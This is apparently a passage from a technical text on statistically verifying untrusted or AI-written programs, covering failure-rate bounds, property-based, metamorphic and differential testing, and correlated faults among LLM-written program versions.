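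The bound for M candidates gives each candidate the same share of the risk. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, use a version in which the shares differ. Before the draw, every possible program gets a weight w, and all the weights together add up to 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n inputs, every program that answers all of them correctly satisfies

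failure rate ≤ (ln(1/w) + ln(1/δ)) / n.

The proof is the same as before, except that a program with weight w gets wδ of the permitted risk δ. If M programs each have weight 1/M, the result is the earlier bound. But the weighted version also covers an infinite set of programs, so nobody has to list the candidates.

Suppose the verifier runs 10,000 inputs with δ = 0.05. If a program passes, the bound on its failure rate is about 0.04% if its weight is one half and about 0.7% if its weight is 2^-100. Chan and Cotterell weight each program by the probability a language model gives it. The bound is valid for any weights fixed in advance, but poor weights make it looser for the programs that matter.

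They mainly consider a user who knows what a program should do but can't write it, such as someone who wants to reformat a column of names. The user supplies the right outputs for inputs that an algorithm selects, and the algorithm looks for the program that fits. With random testing, the number of answers needed grows in proportion to 1/ε. The algorithm still draws a large random set of inputs, but it asks the user only about those that best separate the remaining candidates. If each answer is informative enough, the number of questions doesn't depend on ε. On the benchmark CodeARC, the algorithm raised accuracy by up to 22 percentage points over a language-model agent and used up to 10.5 fewer examples.

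This saving depends on good weights. The algorithm stops once programs that agree on the whole set hold more than half of the remaining probability, and it can settle on the wrong group if the language model gave that group too much weight. Chan and Cotterell find that poorly calibrated weights limit accuracy. A verifier can safely use a language model's weights in the bound, but if it also uses them to skip questions, a prover who knows the model could submit a wrong program to which the model gives a high weight.

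### Rare inputs and users who differ from D

A function that takes one 64-bit number might be wrong for exactly one of the 2^64 possible values. A billion uniform random tests would find that fault with probability about 5 × 10^-11. If they all pass, the resulting upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 × 10^-9, which is valid for this function but would also be valid for one that failed on 55 billion inputs.

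Whether this matters depends on which inputs the program will receive. Suppose that every input is at most c times as likely among users as under D. The users' failure rate is the sum of their probabilities for all the failing inputs. Each term in that sum is at most c times the corresponding term under D, so

users' failure rate ≤ c × failure rate under D ≤ cε.

For the range parser, suppose the verifier draws uniformly from all 501,500 valid inputs, while users send only numbers and ranges between 0 and 99. There are 5,150 such inputs, so if users send them equally often, c is about 97. A failure-rate bound of 0.1% under D then becomes 9.7% for these users. If users also send negative numbers, which D never produces, no finite c exists and the test does not bound their failure rate.

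The verifier can protect itself by drawing half the inputs uniformly and half from a record of real use. Then c is at most 2 for both kinds of input, and doubling the number of runs restores the original bound for each. Without such a mixture or a known c, a bound from one setting may be of little use in another. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that in 1993 nobody could convert a reliability estimate from one environment to another.

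Random tests generally give no bound against an adversary who chooses the input after studying the program, because the adversary needs only one failing input, however rare it is under D. The exceptions are mostly algebraic functions, whose structure lets random checks cover every input. Cryptographers have shown that, under standard assumptions, someone can plant a fault that they can trigger at will but that no efficient tester can find just by running the program.

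### Failure rates of one in a billion

Some software has to fail so rarely that testing takes too long even when D is exactly right. An often-quoted requirement for critical systems in civil aircraft is fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini note that even this limit leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

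Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculate how much testing a similar requirement would take. If the probability of failure in a ten-hour flight is 10^-9, the average time to a failure is about 10^10 hours. That is about 1.14 million years of testing on one copy of the system, or 114 years on 10,000 copies running in parallel. To claim the bound with 95% confidence, the verifier would have to test for three times as long without a failure.

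Running tests faster than inputs arrive in service can shorten testing. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month in service and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. With one input an hour, it is 31.7 years. They expected this to help little in practice, because systems that receive inputs less often tend to do more work on each one, and the tester also has to judge each answer. A flight control system handles ten or more inputs a second, and testers can't lower that rate to shorten the test.

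Repairing the program and extrapolating from the trend doesn't solve the problem either. In one data set that Butler and Finelli use, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of execution. They also warn that a repair can introduce a new fault. For the zero-failure bound, each repaired version is a new program, so its count of failure-free inputs restarts at zero.

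Bounding a failure rate is much easier for ordinary functions that run quickly. If one run takes a millisecond, including the check of the output, a bound of one failure in a million inputs takes about 50 minutes of computing at 95% confidence. A bound of one in a billion takes 35 days on one processor, or less than an hour on 1,000. Returning to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed that with cheap computing, the number of runs may no longer be the weak point, and the question becomes whether the testing software and the oracle are trustworthy. If there is one chance in 10,000 that a bug in the testing software makes every run look like a pass, a billion more runs will not remove that doubt.

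Littlewood and Strigini also deny that their earlier paper set a fixed numerical limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. What a test can establish depends on the system and the budget. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that putting a number on reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

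### Proving part of the program and sampling the rest

A checker can reduce the number of runs by proving that the program is right on most inputs and testing only the others. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) presents a tool for this called DiSE, which combines random sampling with symbolic execution. Symbolic execution follows the branches of a program using symbols in place of numbers. An automated solver then tries to prove that all inputs in a region behave the same way.

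Their example is a simplified safety monitor that takes a whole number. Below 50 it always correctly returns SAFE. From 50 upwards it fails if the number meets a complicated condition that the solver can't analyze. Sampling alone is inefficient because D favors small numbers, and only about one draw in 175 (a probability of 0.0057) is 50 or more. Symbolic execution alone can't determine how often the condition holds.

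DiSE starts with a few random runs, nearly all on inputs below 50. One call to the solver then proves that every input below 50 follows the same path and gives the right answer. These inputs have a total probability of 99.43%, so the failure rate can't exceed 0.57%. To tighten the bound, DiSE samples only inputs of 50 or more, where every run is informative.

The zero-failure bound shows how much this saves. If the unproved region has probability w, the overall failure rate is w times the failure rate inside the region. To keep the overall rate below ε, the verifier needs a bound of only ε/w inside the region, so the number of runs falls to

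n ≥ w × ln(1/δ) / ε.

For the monitor, with ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, that is 18 runs instead of 2,996. Ray and Thakkar make the same calculation for a failure rate of 10^-9. Sampling alone takes about three billion runs, but if a proof covers everything except a region of probability one in a million, 3,000 runs inside that region are enough.

DiSE needs somewhat more runs than this because its stopping point depends on the results so far. An ordinary confidence interval is valid only for a number of runs fixed in advance. DiSE uses wider intervals that hold at every number of runs simultaneously, so stopping early doesn't invalidate them. The total error it reports is the statistical uncertainty in the regions it has sampled plus the full probability of any region it has neither sampled nor proved. At each step, it takes the action that should reduce this total most for the computation required.

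The advantage depends heavily on the program. Ray and Thakkar compared three methods on 126 programs from a software verification competition. DiSE found the exact failure rate for 59 of them, symbolic execution alone for 51, and sampling alone for none. But sampling had the smallest median margin of error, at 0.0005, compared with 0.0030 for DiSE and 0.043 for symbolic execution. DiSE gave a narrower interval than sampling on 64 programs and a wider one on 62. Sampling used a number of runs fixed in advance, which partly explains its narrow intervals.

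Ray and Thakkar started with 601 programs and removed those that took no inputs or that the tool couldn't handle or finish, which left the 126. The competition doesn't specify how often each input occurs, so Ray and Thakkar assumed that small numbers were more common. The guarantee holds only for the stated distribution D, which has to be known exactly. Estimating D from usage records adds error that DiSE doesn't yet account for.

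### A guarantee across many prompts

These bounds apply to a single program. A company that accepts code from a model every day might care more about the share of accepted programs that are wrong, and δ does not measure that. Jeong, Kim and Park (2026), in *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation*, bound this share by letting the system answer "I don't know" to some prompts.

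The method starts with a set of calibration problems, which are programming problems with reference solutions. For each problem, the model writes a program, and a fuzzer generates inputs to compare the program with the reference solution. The method labels the program correct if the test results support a pass rate above a chosen level. Each program also has a confidence score, based on the probability the model assigned to its own text. The method looks for a threshold on this score such that few of the programs above it are wrong. On new prompts, the system returns code only if the score reaches the threshold. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration problems, the share of wrong programs among those it returns is at most the bound that the method reports.

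Jeong and colleagues aimed for at most 30% wrong programs from OpenAI's GPT-4o on the problem set APPS. The threshold reduced the share of wrong programs from 43.1% to 22.4%, but the system answered only about a third of the prompts. On Mercury, an easier set, the model already met the same target, and the threshold removed almost nothing. If no threshold can reach the target, the method reports the lowest bound it can support.

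In these experiments, a program counted as correct if it gave the right output on at least 65% of the generated tests, so many of the "correct" programs could have serious faults. A stricter standard would probably lead the system to decline more prompts.

The guarantee also requires new prompts to come from the same distribution as the calibration problems. If users start asking for harder programs, the share of wrong ones can rise above the bound. The bound is an average over prompts, so errors may be concentrated in one kind of task even when the distribution stays the same. A verifier who needs a bound for one program still has to draw inputs and run the program on them.

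## Properties and input generators when the right answer is unknown

All the bounds on a failure rate assume an oracle that can tell right outputs from wrong ones. But a verifier who could not have written the program usually can't produce the right outputs either. Working out 2,996 of them by hand is rarely practical, and writing a program to do it means solving the original task. Software testers call this the oracle problem.

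Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Someone who can't factor a large number can still multiply the factors a program returns and compare the product with the input. *Effective LLM Code Refinement via Property-Oriented and Structurally Minimal Feedback* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured this difference for a 32-billion-parameter version of the language model DeepSeek-R1 on 100 programming problems. The model wrote a correct solution to 63 of them, and for 87 it wrote a check that separated correct solutions from incorrect ones. On the 34 hard problems, it solved 11 and wrote a working check for 26, which left nearly a quarter without one.

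### How a property-based test works

A property is a statement that must hold for every valid input. In symbols, if f is the program and P is the property, the claim is

for every valid input x: P(x, f(x)) is true.

Property-based testing checks this claim on many generated inputs. Claessen and Hughes introduced the method in 2000 with QuickCheck, a library for the programming language Haskell, and Hypothesis is a similar library for Python. The libraries run the test, but the user has to decide what to check and which inputs are valid (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026, *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*). A test takes four steps.

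1. The user writes the property as code that returns true or false for an input and its output.
2. The user builds a generator from parts that the library supplies, such as "an integer" or "a list of integers".
3. The library draws an input, runs the program and evaluates the property. It repeats this a set number of times, 100 by default in Hypothesis.
4. If an input fails, the library shrinks it. It tries simpler versions of the input, keeps any that still fail, and stops when it can't find a simpler one.

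A checker could test the range parser that crashes on negative numbers against the property "the program returns a list without crashing", using a generator that draws numbers and ranges between −999 and 999. The first failing input might be "-417-902". Shrinking would drop the second number and then reduce the first, leaving "-1", which makes the cause much easier to see. Each simpler version must still be a valid input, or the library may report a failure that doesn't matter.

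### Completing the specification of a sort

Suppose the program should sort a list of integers. Every correct sorting program satisfies the property "the output is in order", but so does a program that always returns an empty list. The property also has to require that the output contains the same elements as the input.

This second part is easy to write too weakly. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) gave a coding agent a list of sample properties, including that a sorted list has the same set of values as the original. A set ignores repeats, so a program that loses one of two equal elements would satisfy this property. Also requiring the same length would catch that program but still allow other errors. The table shows five possible outputs for the input [2, 1, 2], of which only the last is right.

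| Output | In order | Same set of values | Same length | Rearrangement of the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [] | yes | no | no | no |
| [1, 2] | yes | yes | no | no |
| [1, 1, 2] | yes | yes | yes | no |
| [2, 1, 2] | no | yes | yes | yes |
| [1, 2, 2] | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A rearrangement contains each value exactly as many times as the input does, so the verifier can check this property by counting, without being able to sort. Together, "in order" and "a rearrangement of the input" specify the output completely. Being a rearrangement determines which numbers appear and how often, and being in order determines where they go, so exactly one list satisfies both properties for each input.

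*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) specifies a harder variant, in which a program sorts only the elements at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on. The specification requires that those elements are in order, that the others stay where they were, and that the whole output is a rearrangement of the input. Without the last requirement, a program could write zeros at those positions and still pass.

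### What a pass bounds

Call the probability that the program violates the property on an input drawn from D its violation rate. If every right output satisfies the property, then every violation means a wrong output, so

violation rate ≤ failure rate.

Hypothesis runs a test on 100 inputs by default. If 100 independently drawn inputs all pass, the 95% upper bound on how often the program violates the property is about 3%. This also bounds how often the program is wrong only if the property is complete, meaning that every wrong output violates it. For example, a sorting program that always returns an empty list never violates "the output is in order", but it is wrong on every nonempty list.

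He and colleagues provide some evidence of how large this gap can be. On the benchmark LiveCodeBench, 25.3% of the model's solutions ran normally but gave wrong answers. After the researchers inserted properties that a model had written, 12.6% still gave wrong answers without violating any of the properties, so the properties caught only about half of the wrong solutions.

A property can also be so strict that the verifier rejects correct programs. *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* (Vikram, Sunshine and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a test that OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote for a function that converts dates to numbered weeks. The test assumed that a date never belongs to a week of the previous year. But 1 January 2021 falls in week 53 of 2020, so a correct program fails on a few dates. In terms of interactive proofs, a property that is too weak raises the soundness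 error for the claim that the program is correct, and one that is too strict reduces completeness.

### Comparing outputs on related inputs

A verifier who can check little about a single output may still be able to check how the outputs for related inputs compare. For example, a verifier who can't compute a sine can run the program on x and π − x and check that the outputs are equal, because sin(π − x) = sin(x). This is more useful than checking that each output lies between −1 and 1, which rules out very little. A rule that connects the outputs for related inputs is called a metamorphic relation. *Metamorphic Testing* (2020), the online version of a report from 1998, proposes using such relations to build new tests from earlier ones that appeared to succeed, without assuming that an oracle exists.

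The range parser also has a metamorphic relation. Splitting a range in two should never change the combined result, so the list for "4-7" followed by the list for "8-12" must equal the list for "4-12". If the verifier happened to draw "417-902", this check would expose a parser that is wrong only on that range, because the parser would still handle the two parts correctly. But metamorphic relations detect only inconsistencies, so a parser that doubles every number would pass, and so would one that always returns an empty list.

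If a relation fails, at least one of the outputs is wrong, but the verifier may not know which. The verifier should run each related input in its own fresh process, as with the check on multiplication by 7, which was a metamorphic relation.

These relations are particularly useful when there is no single right answer. The coding agent in Naziri and colleagues' study tested servers that run language models by checking that a response stays the same while the server handles other requests. For a job scheduler, the agent checked that the instruction "@weekly" gives the same times as the equivalent line of numbers. About 21% of the agent's tests mainly used metamorphic relations, and another 19% compared the program with a second implementation.

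### The generator decides what can be found

Even a complete property finds nothing if the generator never produces an input that triggers the fault. Suppose a sorting program works except that it drops repeated elements. The verifier uses both sorting properties and draws lists of 100 integers uniformly from all 64-bit values. A list contains 4,950 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 2^-64, so the probability of any repeat is about

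4,950 / 2^64 ≈ 3 × 10^-16.

A billion such lists would still almost certainly miss the fault. If the verifier draws the integers from 0 to 99 instead, a list without repeats must contain each number exactly once. The probability of that is about 10^-42, so the first list will almost certainly expose the fault.

But the smaller range can hide other faults. Some programs decide which of two numbers is larger by subtracting them and looking at the sign. With random signed 64-bit integers, the difference doesn't fit in 64 bits for about a quarter of pairs, and the sign comes out wrong. This never happens with numbers from 0 to 99. A verifier who draws half the lists from each range would catch both faults.

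In *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*, Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 write property-based tests and ordinary example tests for 16 faulty reference solutions from HumanEval, a collection of short Python problems. After they removed incorrect tests, each kind detected 11 of the 16 faults, and the two together detected 13. With so few programs, this doesn't show that either kind is generally better.

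In two cases, generated inputs and example tests each caught a fault that the other missed. One function should have returned x if a number n was prime and y otherwise, but it also returned x when n was zero or negative. The example tests caught this because they included 0 and −7. Every generator drew n from 1 upwards, so no number of runs could have found the fault. Another function computed Fibonacci numbers too slowly. The generator went up to the 100th number and hit the time limit, but the examples stopped at the 35th and missed the problem.

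Many programs also accept only inputs that meet some condition. *Underpinning Property-Based Testing* (2026) notes that valid inputs are often extremely rare among all possible inputs. If a random input is valid with probability p, the generator needs 1/p attempts on average to find one, and *Complexity Theory of Randomised Testing* (2026) notes that this number can grow exponentially with input size. For instance, a search function may require a sorted list. Ten different numbers drawn at random are in order only once in 3,628,800 attempts on average, so it is much better to draw them and then sort them.

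A generator that builds valid inputs directly may miss some of them. As *Complexity Theory of Randomised Testing* explains, the test then checks a narrower property, which applies only to the inputs the generator can produce. A generator that also produces invalid inputs can cause test failures that don't come from faults in the code.

Predicting which inputs a generator will favor can also be hard. Suppose a generator builds arithmetic expressions by repeatedly choosing either a number or an operation on two smaller expressions. If it chooses an operation 40% of the time, the average expression has five parts, although 60% of expressions are just a single number. If it chose an operation 60% of the time, a third of the expressions would never end. *Tuning Random Generators* (Tjoa, Garg and Goldstein, 2025) describes choosing such probabilities by hand as tedious and offers a method that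 adjusts them automatically towards a stated goal, such as more varied inputs.

The checker can also prove facts about the generator. *Underpinning Property-Based Testing* provides a library for doing this in the proof language Lean. If a proof shows that at least 10% of generated lists contain a repeat, about 30 runs give a 95% chance of finding a fault that every repeat triggers.

A test can also miss faults because of how it discards inputs. Naziri and colleagues describe a test of the database PostgreSQL whose generator drew sort keys from only five numbers and an empty value, so rows often tied. The test found a fault on an input with tied rows. But it also discarded every query the server rejected, so it couldn't detect a server that rejected valid queries. An untrusted program could exploit such a rule by reporting an error on every input it can't handle. To prevent this, the verifier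 has to decide whether an input is valid before running the program.

### Properties written by language models

Thinking of good properties takes time and knowledge of the subject, so researchers have tried using language models to do it. Vikram and colleagues had three models write tests from the documentation for 40 functions in ten Python libraries. In the best set-up, which used GPT-4, 42% of the tests ran without errors and passed on the real library. The libraries are widely used, so most of the other tests were probably faulty. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and wrote the tests without running them.

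Maaz and colleagues let a coding agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 read the code, run its own tests and decide whether a failure was a real fault. They told it to test only properties explicitly stated in the code. On 933 modules from 100 Python packages, the agent produced 984 bug reports. The researchers reviewed 50 reports drawn from the 80% that the model had scored highest, and judged 28 to be real faults and 16 worth sending to the maintainers. Of the 21 reports with the top score under a later scoring scheme, 18 were real faults.

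One of the real faults was in NumPy, a widely used library for numerical computing. A function that draws random numbers from a distribution with no negative values sometimes returned negative numbers because of rounding errors. Testing the property "no result is negative" was enough to find the fault, and the maintainers accepted a fix.

Naziri and colleagues used the same kind of agent with Claude Opus 5 on ten programs in five domains: deep learning libraries, databases, system software, compilers, and servers for language models. They reported 180 faults to maintainers. Other people had independently reported 44 of these after the model's training cutoff, which suggests that the agent didn't get them from its training data. Of the other 136, maintainers have confirmed 65, including 23 that they have fixed, and rejected 3. The remaining 68 await a response. Only 24 of the 180 faults caused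 a crash, an uncaught error or a hang. The rest produced wrong results, which a test can't detect without a property or some other oracle.

The low number of rejections reflects heavy filtering. The agent revised tests that it considered wrong, another agent discarded false alarms, and the researchers reproduced every fault before reporting it. When the researchers examined 30 failures of the agent's finished tests, only 9 were real faults. The true share of real faults among such failures could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%. That share would probably be higher for new, untested code, but a verifier who automatically rejects every program that fails a model-written property is likely to reject some correct programs.

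Properties can also help a model correct its code before anyone decides whether to accept it. In He and colleagues' system, one agent writes a program, and another writes five properties and 64 test inputs per round. The second agent discards properties that contradict the problem's public examples, then reports the shortest input on which the program violates one of the remaining properties. With DeepSeek-R1, the system solved 76.5% of the LiveCodeBench problems after up to five rounds, compared with 64.4% at the start.

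Properties alone accounted for only a small part of this gain. Choosing the shortest failing input added 2.8 percentage points, using properties added 1.3, discarding the contradictory ones added 3.1, and repeating the process added 4.9. A bad property could cancel much of the benefit of using properties. A competing method that used no properties reached 73.6% with the same number of attempts.

### When the prover writes the property or the generator

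In these studies, nobody was trying to deceive the verifier. An untrusted prover who writes the property could choose a weak one, such as "the output is a list", and one who writes the generator could avoid every input that the program gets wrong. The statistical bound would still hold in both cases, but only for that property and that input distribution, which might not be the ones the verifier cares about.

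A verifier can still use a property that the prover wrote if it can read the property and agree that it expresses what the program should do. The two sorting properties take a few lines of code, while a fast sorting program may take hundreds. Generators are harder to judge by reading. For example, lists of 100 random 64-bit integers almost never contain a repeat, even though they sound like a thorough test. The verifier should therefore write its own generator if possible, or at least draw a large sample and count how often features like repeats, negative numbers and empty inputs occur. It must also settle on both the property and the generator before drawing the seed.

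An honest author may still make the same mistake in the program and the property. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined specifications that models wrote for faulty code. When a faulty program satisfied its specification, the specification had more often copied the fault than been too loose to rule it out. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, copied faults made up 82% of these cases. This is a good reason to write properties from the original request, preferably before seeing the code.

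Using a different model to write the properties made little difference in He and colleagues' experiments. The system solved 76.5% of the LiveCodeBench problems when DeepSeek-R1 wrote both the code and the properties, 76.1% when Qwen3-30B wrote the properties, and 74.9% when Qwen2.5-Coder did. He and colleagues see this as evidence that properties overcome the mistakes a model repeats when it checks its own work. The result suggests that a second model isn't essential for improving code, but we can't tell from an average score which faults were missed by both the code writer and the property writer. The experiment also didn't include a prover trying to get a faulty program accepted.

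If the author can revise the tests, the final version may also omit inputs that failed. Naziri and colleagues found that their agent had reported a failure in a PyTorch function for calls with no dimensions to rearrange, but that its final test no longer generated such calls. The agent's report preserved the failure in this case, but a verifier who received only the final test would have seen it pass. Verifiers should therefore ask for a record of every failing input and every change to the generator.

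### Testing a property for emptiness

A property can look like a real check but hold for almost any output. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) gives the example of a model asserting that a list's length is at least zero. Proving that a program satisfies such a property doesn't help show that the program is correct. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), a proof tool confirmed that some programs met specifications written by Claude Opus 4.5, but separate tests showed that the specifications also allowed wrong results.

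The remedy is to give the property outputs that it should reject. Vikram and colleagues did this with "property mutants", which run the original function and then deliberately spoil the result, for example by reversing a list of running totals. A test detects a mutant by failing on it, which requires both a suitable property and a generator that produces lists with more than one element. Tests that worked on the original functions detected between 44% and 80% of the mutants, depending on the model and the prompt. But even GPT-4's best set had working tests for only 20.5% of the documented properties.

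A verifier can use this method without knowing any right outputs, as long as each input has exactly one. It runs the program on an input, changes the output, and checks both versions against the property. At most one version can be right, so if both satisfy the property, a wrong answer has satisfied it. For the input [2, 1, 2], both [1, 2, 2] and [1, 2] satisfy the property "in order", so that property is incomplete.

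Useful changes to an output include deleting an element, altering one value, returning the input unchanged and returning the output for a different input. The last change exposes any property that ignores the input. If several answers are acceptable, as when two routes are equally short, the verifier has to choose changes that clearly make the output wrong. A property that rejects every changed output might still accept other wrong outputs. *Towards LLM-assisted High-Quality Property Generation for Solidity Smart Contracts* (2026) scores properties by the share of injected faults they detect.

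The verifier should also check that a property accepts outputs known to be right. In He and colleagues' test on 100 problems, discarding checks that contradicted the public examples raised the number of problems with a working check from 87 to 93. Yang and colleagues tested formal specifications of 164 HumanEval problems. Each had to accept all the known right outputs and reject ten wrong ones obtained from deliberately damaged solutions. Only 28% of the specifications from Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview passed, and 1% of those from DeepSeek-V3.1.

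These low scores mostly reflect invalid syntax and the difficulty of the proofs. Every specification that accepted all the right outputs also passed the test with wrong outputs. But Yang and colleagues counted a wrong output as rejected unless a model could prove that the specification accepted it, so some weak specifications may have passed.

A property with a condition, such as "if the list contains a repeat, the output contains it too", can also be empty because it holds automatically whenever the condition is false. The verifier should count how many draws meet the condition. If only 5 out of 2,996 lists contain a repeat and the code passes on all of them, the verifier can conclude with 95% confidence only that the code violates the property on at most 45% of such lists.

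## Comparing the program with a second implementation

A property often describes only part of what a program should do. A second program for the same task gives a full answer for every input, so the verifier can compare the two outputs without working out the correct output itself. This is called differential testing. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how engineers at the computer maker DIGITAL used it to test C compilers.

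A generator produced random inputs, and scripts ran each one through several compilers. If every run finished with the same output, the scripts discarded the test. If the outputs differed, or if only the compiler under test crashed or never finished, the scripts saved the test for a person to examine. McKeeman argues that running millions of tests and looking only at the few whose results differ takes less effort than working out each result by hand. Since each saved test takes somebody's time, he recommends the method for software that already has few known errors.

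### Where the reference comes from

The verifier compares the untrusted program against a second program, called the reference. The reference can be slow but simple. A verifier who couldn't write a fast route planner may still be able to write one that tries every order of visiting the stops. Nine stops have 362,880 orders, which a computer can try quickly, but 20 stops have far too many. The comparison therefore covers only small inputs, and the verifier will miss any fault that appears only on large ones.

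An older release of the same program can also serve as the second implementation. Gulzar, Zhu and Han, in *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, describe how engineers at Google run two versions on the same input. This is good at catching accidental changes, but a new release usually keeps much of the old code, so the comparison can miss errors that both versions share.

For some tasks, independent versions already exist. The compiler researcher John Regehr points out on his blog that there are dozens of independent C compilers.

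The reference can also be a program with a proof. In *VeriContest*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) provide 1,006 programming problems, each with a program and a machine-checked proof that the program meets its formal specification. They run each program on about 246 generated inputs to get the expected outputs. Tests with wrong outputs exposed 60 specifications that were too weak, even though people had reviewed them. The programs had also passed the contest websites' tests, so the proofs aren't the only evidence that the expected outputs are correct.

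The verifier can ask a language model to write the program again from the original request. This takes very little effort, but it only helps if the two programs don't contain the same mistakes.

### What agreement bounds

Let d be the probability that the two programs disagree on an input drawn from D, and a the probability that the reference is wrong on such an input. Whenever the candidate is wrong, there are two possibilities. Either the reference is right, so the outputs differ, or the reference is wrong too. Therefore

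candidate's failure rate ≤ d + a.

If the programs agree on 2,996 random inputs, the verifier can claim, with δ = 0.05, that their disagreement rate d is at most 0.001. If the reference's error rate a is at most 0.01, the candidate's failure rate is at most 0.001 + 0.01 = 0.011. A million agreeing runs would lower this bound only to about 0.010003, because the runs don't measure a.

The verifier has to estimate *a*, the reference's error rate, separately. It could check the reference's outputs by hand on 300 random inputs, and if all are right, *a* is at most 1% with 95% confidence. Each of the two bounds then has a 5% risk of being wrong, so the combined bound of 1.1% has a risk of up to 10%.

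This bound holds against any prover. The only errors that escape the comparison are those where both programs give the same wrong output, and a prover who copies the reference will share all of them. If the two programs failed independently, the bound would be much better. Call the candidate's failure rate p. The probability that both programs are wrong on the same input would then be p × a, so

p ≤ d + p × a, which gives p ≤ d / (1 − a).

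With the same numbers, this comes to 0.00101 instead of 0.011. To claim the smaller figure, a verifier needs evidence that the errors are independent, and must at least keep the prover from accessing the reference.

If an input has only one right output, a disagreement shows that at least one of the programs is wrong, but not which. Suppose the reference is wrong on 1% of inputs. A perfect candidate would then agree with it on all 2,996 inputs less than once in a trillion attempts. So a verifier who rejects at the first disagreement would reject nearly every correct program, and a candidate that agreed every time would almost certainly share the reference's errors. The verifier has to investigate each disagreement by hand, by checking a property of the outputs, or by running a third program and taking the majority. If the reference is wrong, the verifier should correct it and start again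 with fresh inputs.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Engineers relied on independent errors well before language models could write code. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the finished system runs all the versions and uses the majority's output. Engineers predicted the reliability of such systems by assuming that the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

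Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. The program reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. To decide, it evaluates 15 conditions, such as whether the echoes fit inside a circle of a given radius, and each run produces 241 yes-or-no results. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had been through several million tests in an earlier study.

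Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, about 127 such inputs would be expected, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong result in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. More than one student tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that the points also lie on a line when the angle is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson attributed both mistakes to gaps in the students' knowledge of mathematics rather than to the specification.

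In their data, version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 of the million inputs, and version 20, from California, failed on 936, including all 323 on which version 8 failed. If the two programs had failed independently, they would be expected to share about 0.3 failures. A verifier who used version 20 as the reference for version 8 would have had a wrong reference on every input on which version 8 failed.

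The comparison might still have exposed version 8, because Knight and Leveson counted failures on the same input whether or not the wrong outputs matched. Two programs that fail on the same input can be wrong in different places among the 241 results. If the verifier compared only the final launch decision, any two wrong decisions would agree, so it is worth comparing as much of the output as possible.

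### Mistakes that language models share

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with coding agents in place of students. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 random tests. Of these, 27 made no errors in the million main tests, a much better record than the students'.

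The remaining errors overlapped heavily. Two or more programs failed on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. The 21 programs with at least one failure form 210 pairs, and in 121 of them both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. In 87 of those 121 pairs, the programs came from different agent systems, so switching to another company's agent often led to the same failures.

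Most of this overlap came from one geometric mistake. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle has radius 5, but the circle through all three has radius 13. If the given radius is 8, a program with this mistake wrongly reports that the points don't fit. Since the answer can only be yes or no, another program with the same mistake will give the same wrong answer, and comparing the two won't reveal the mistake.

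Ron and colleagues also tested every group of three programs, using a majority vote. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three, which they take as strong evidence that the approach is useful. However, one program with 10,469 failures accounts for 218 of the 387, and any two correct programs outvote it. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

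That experiment used only one specification. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 contest problems in five languages. For each pair of programs, they compared the number of tests both failed with the number expected by chance, given how many each failed. On average, 65.9% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance, rising to 71.8% on tests of edge cases.

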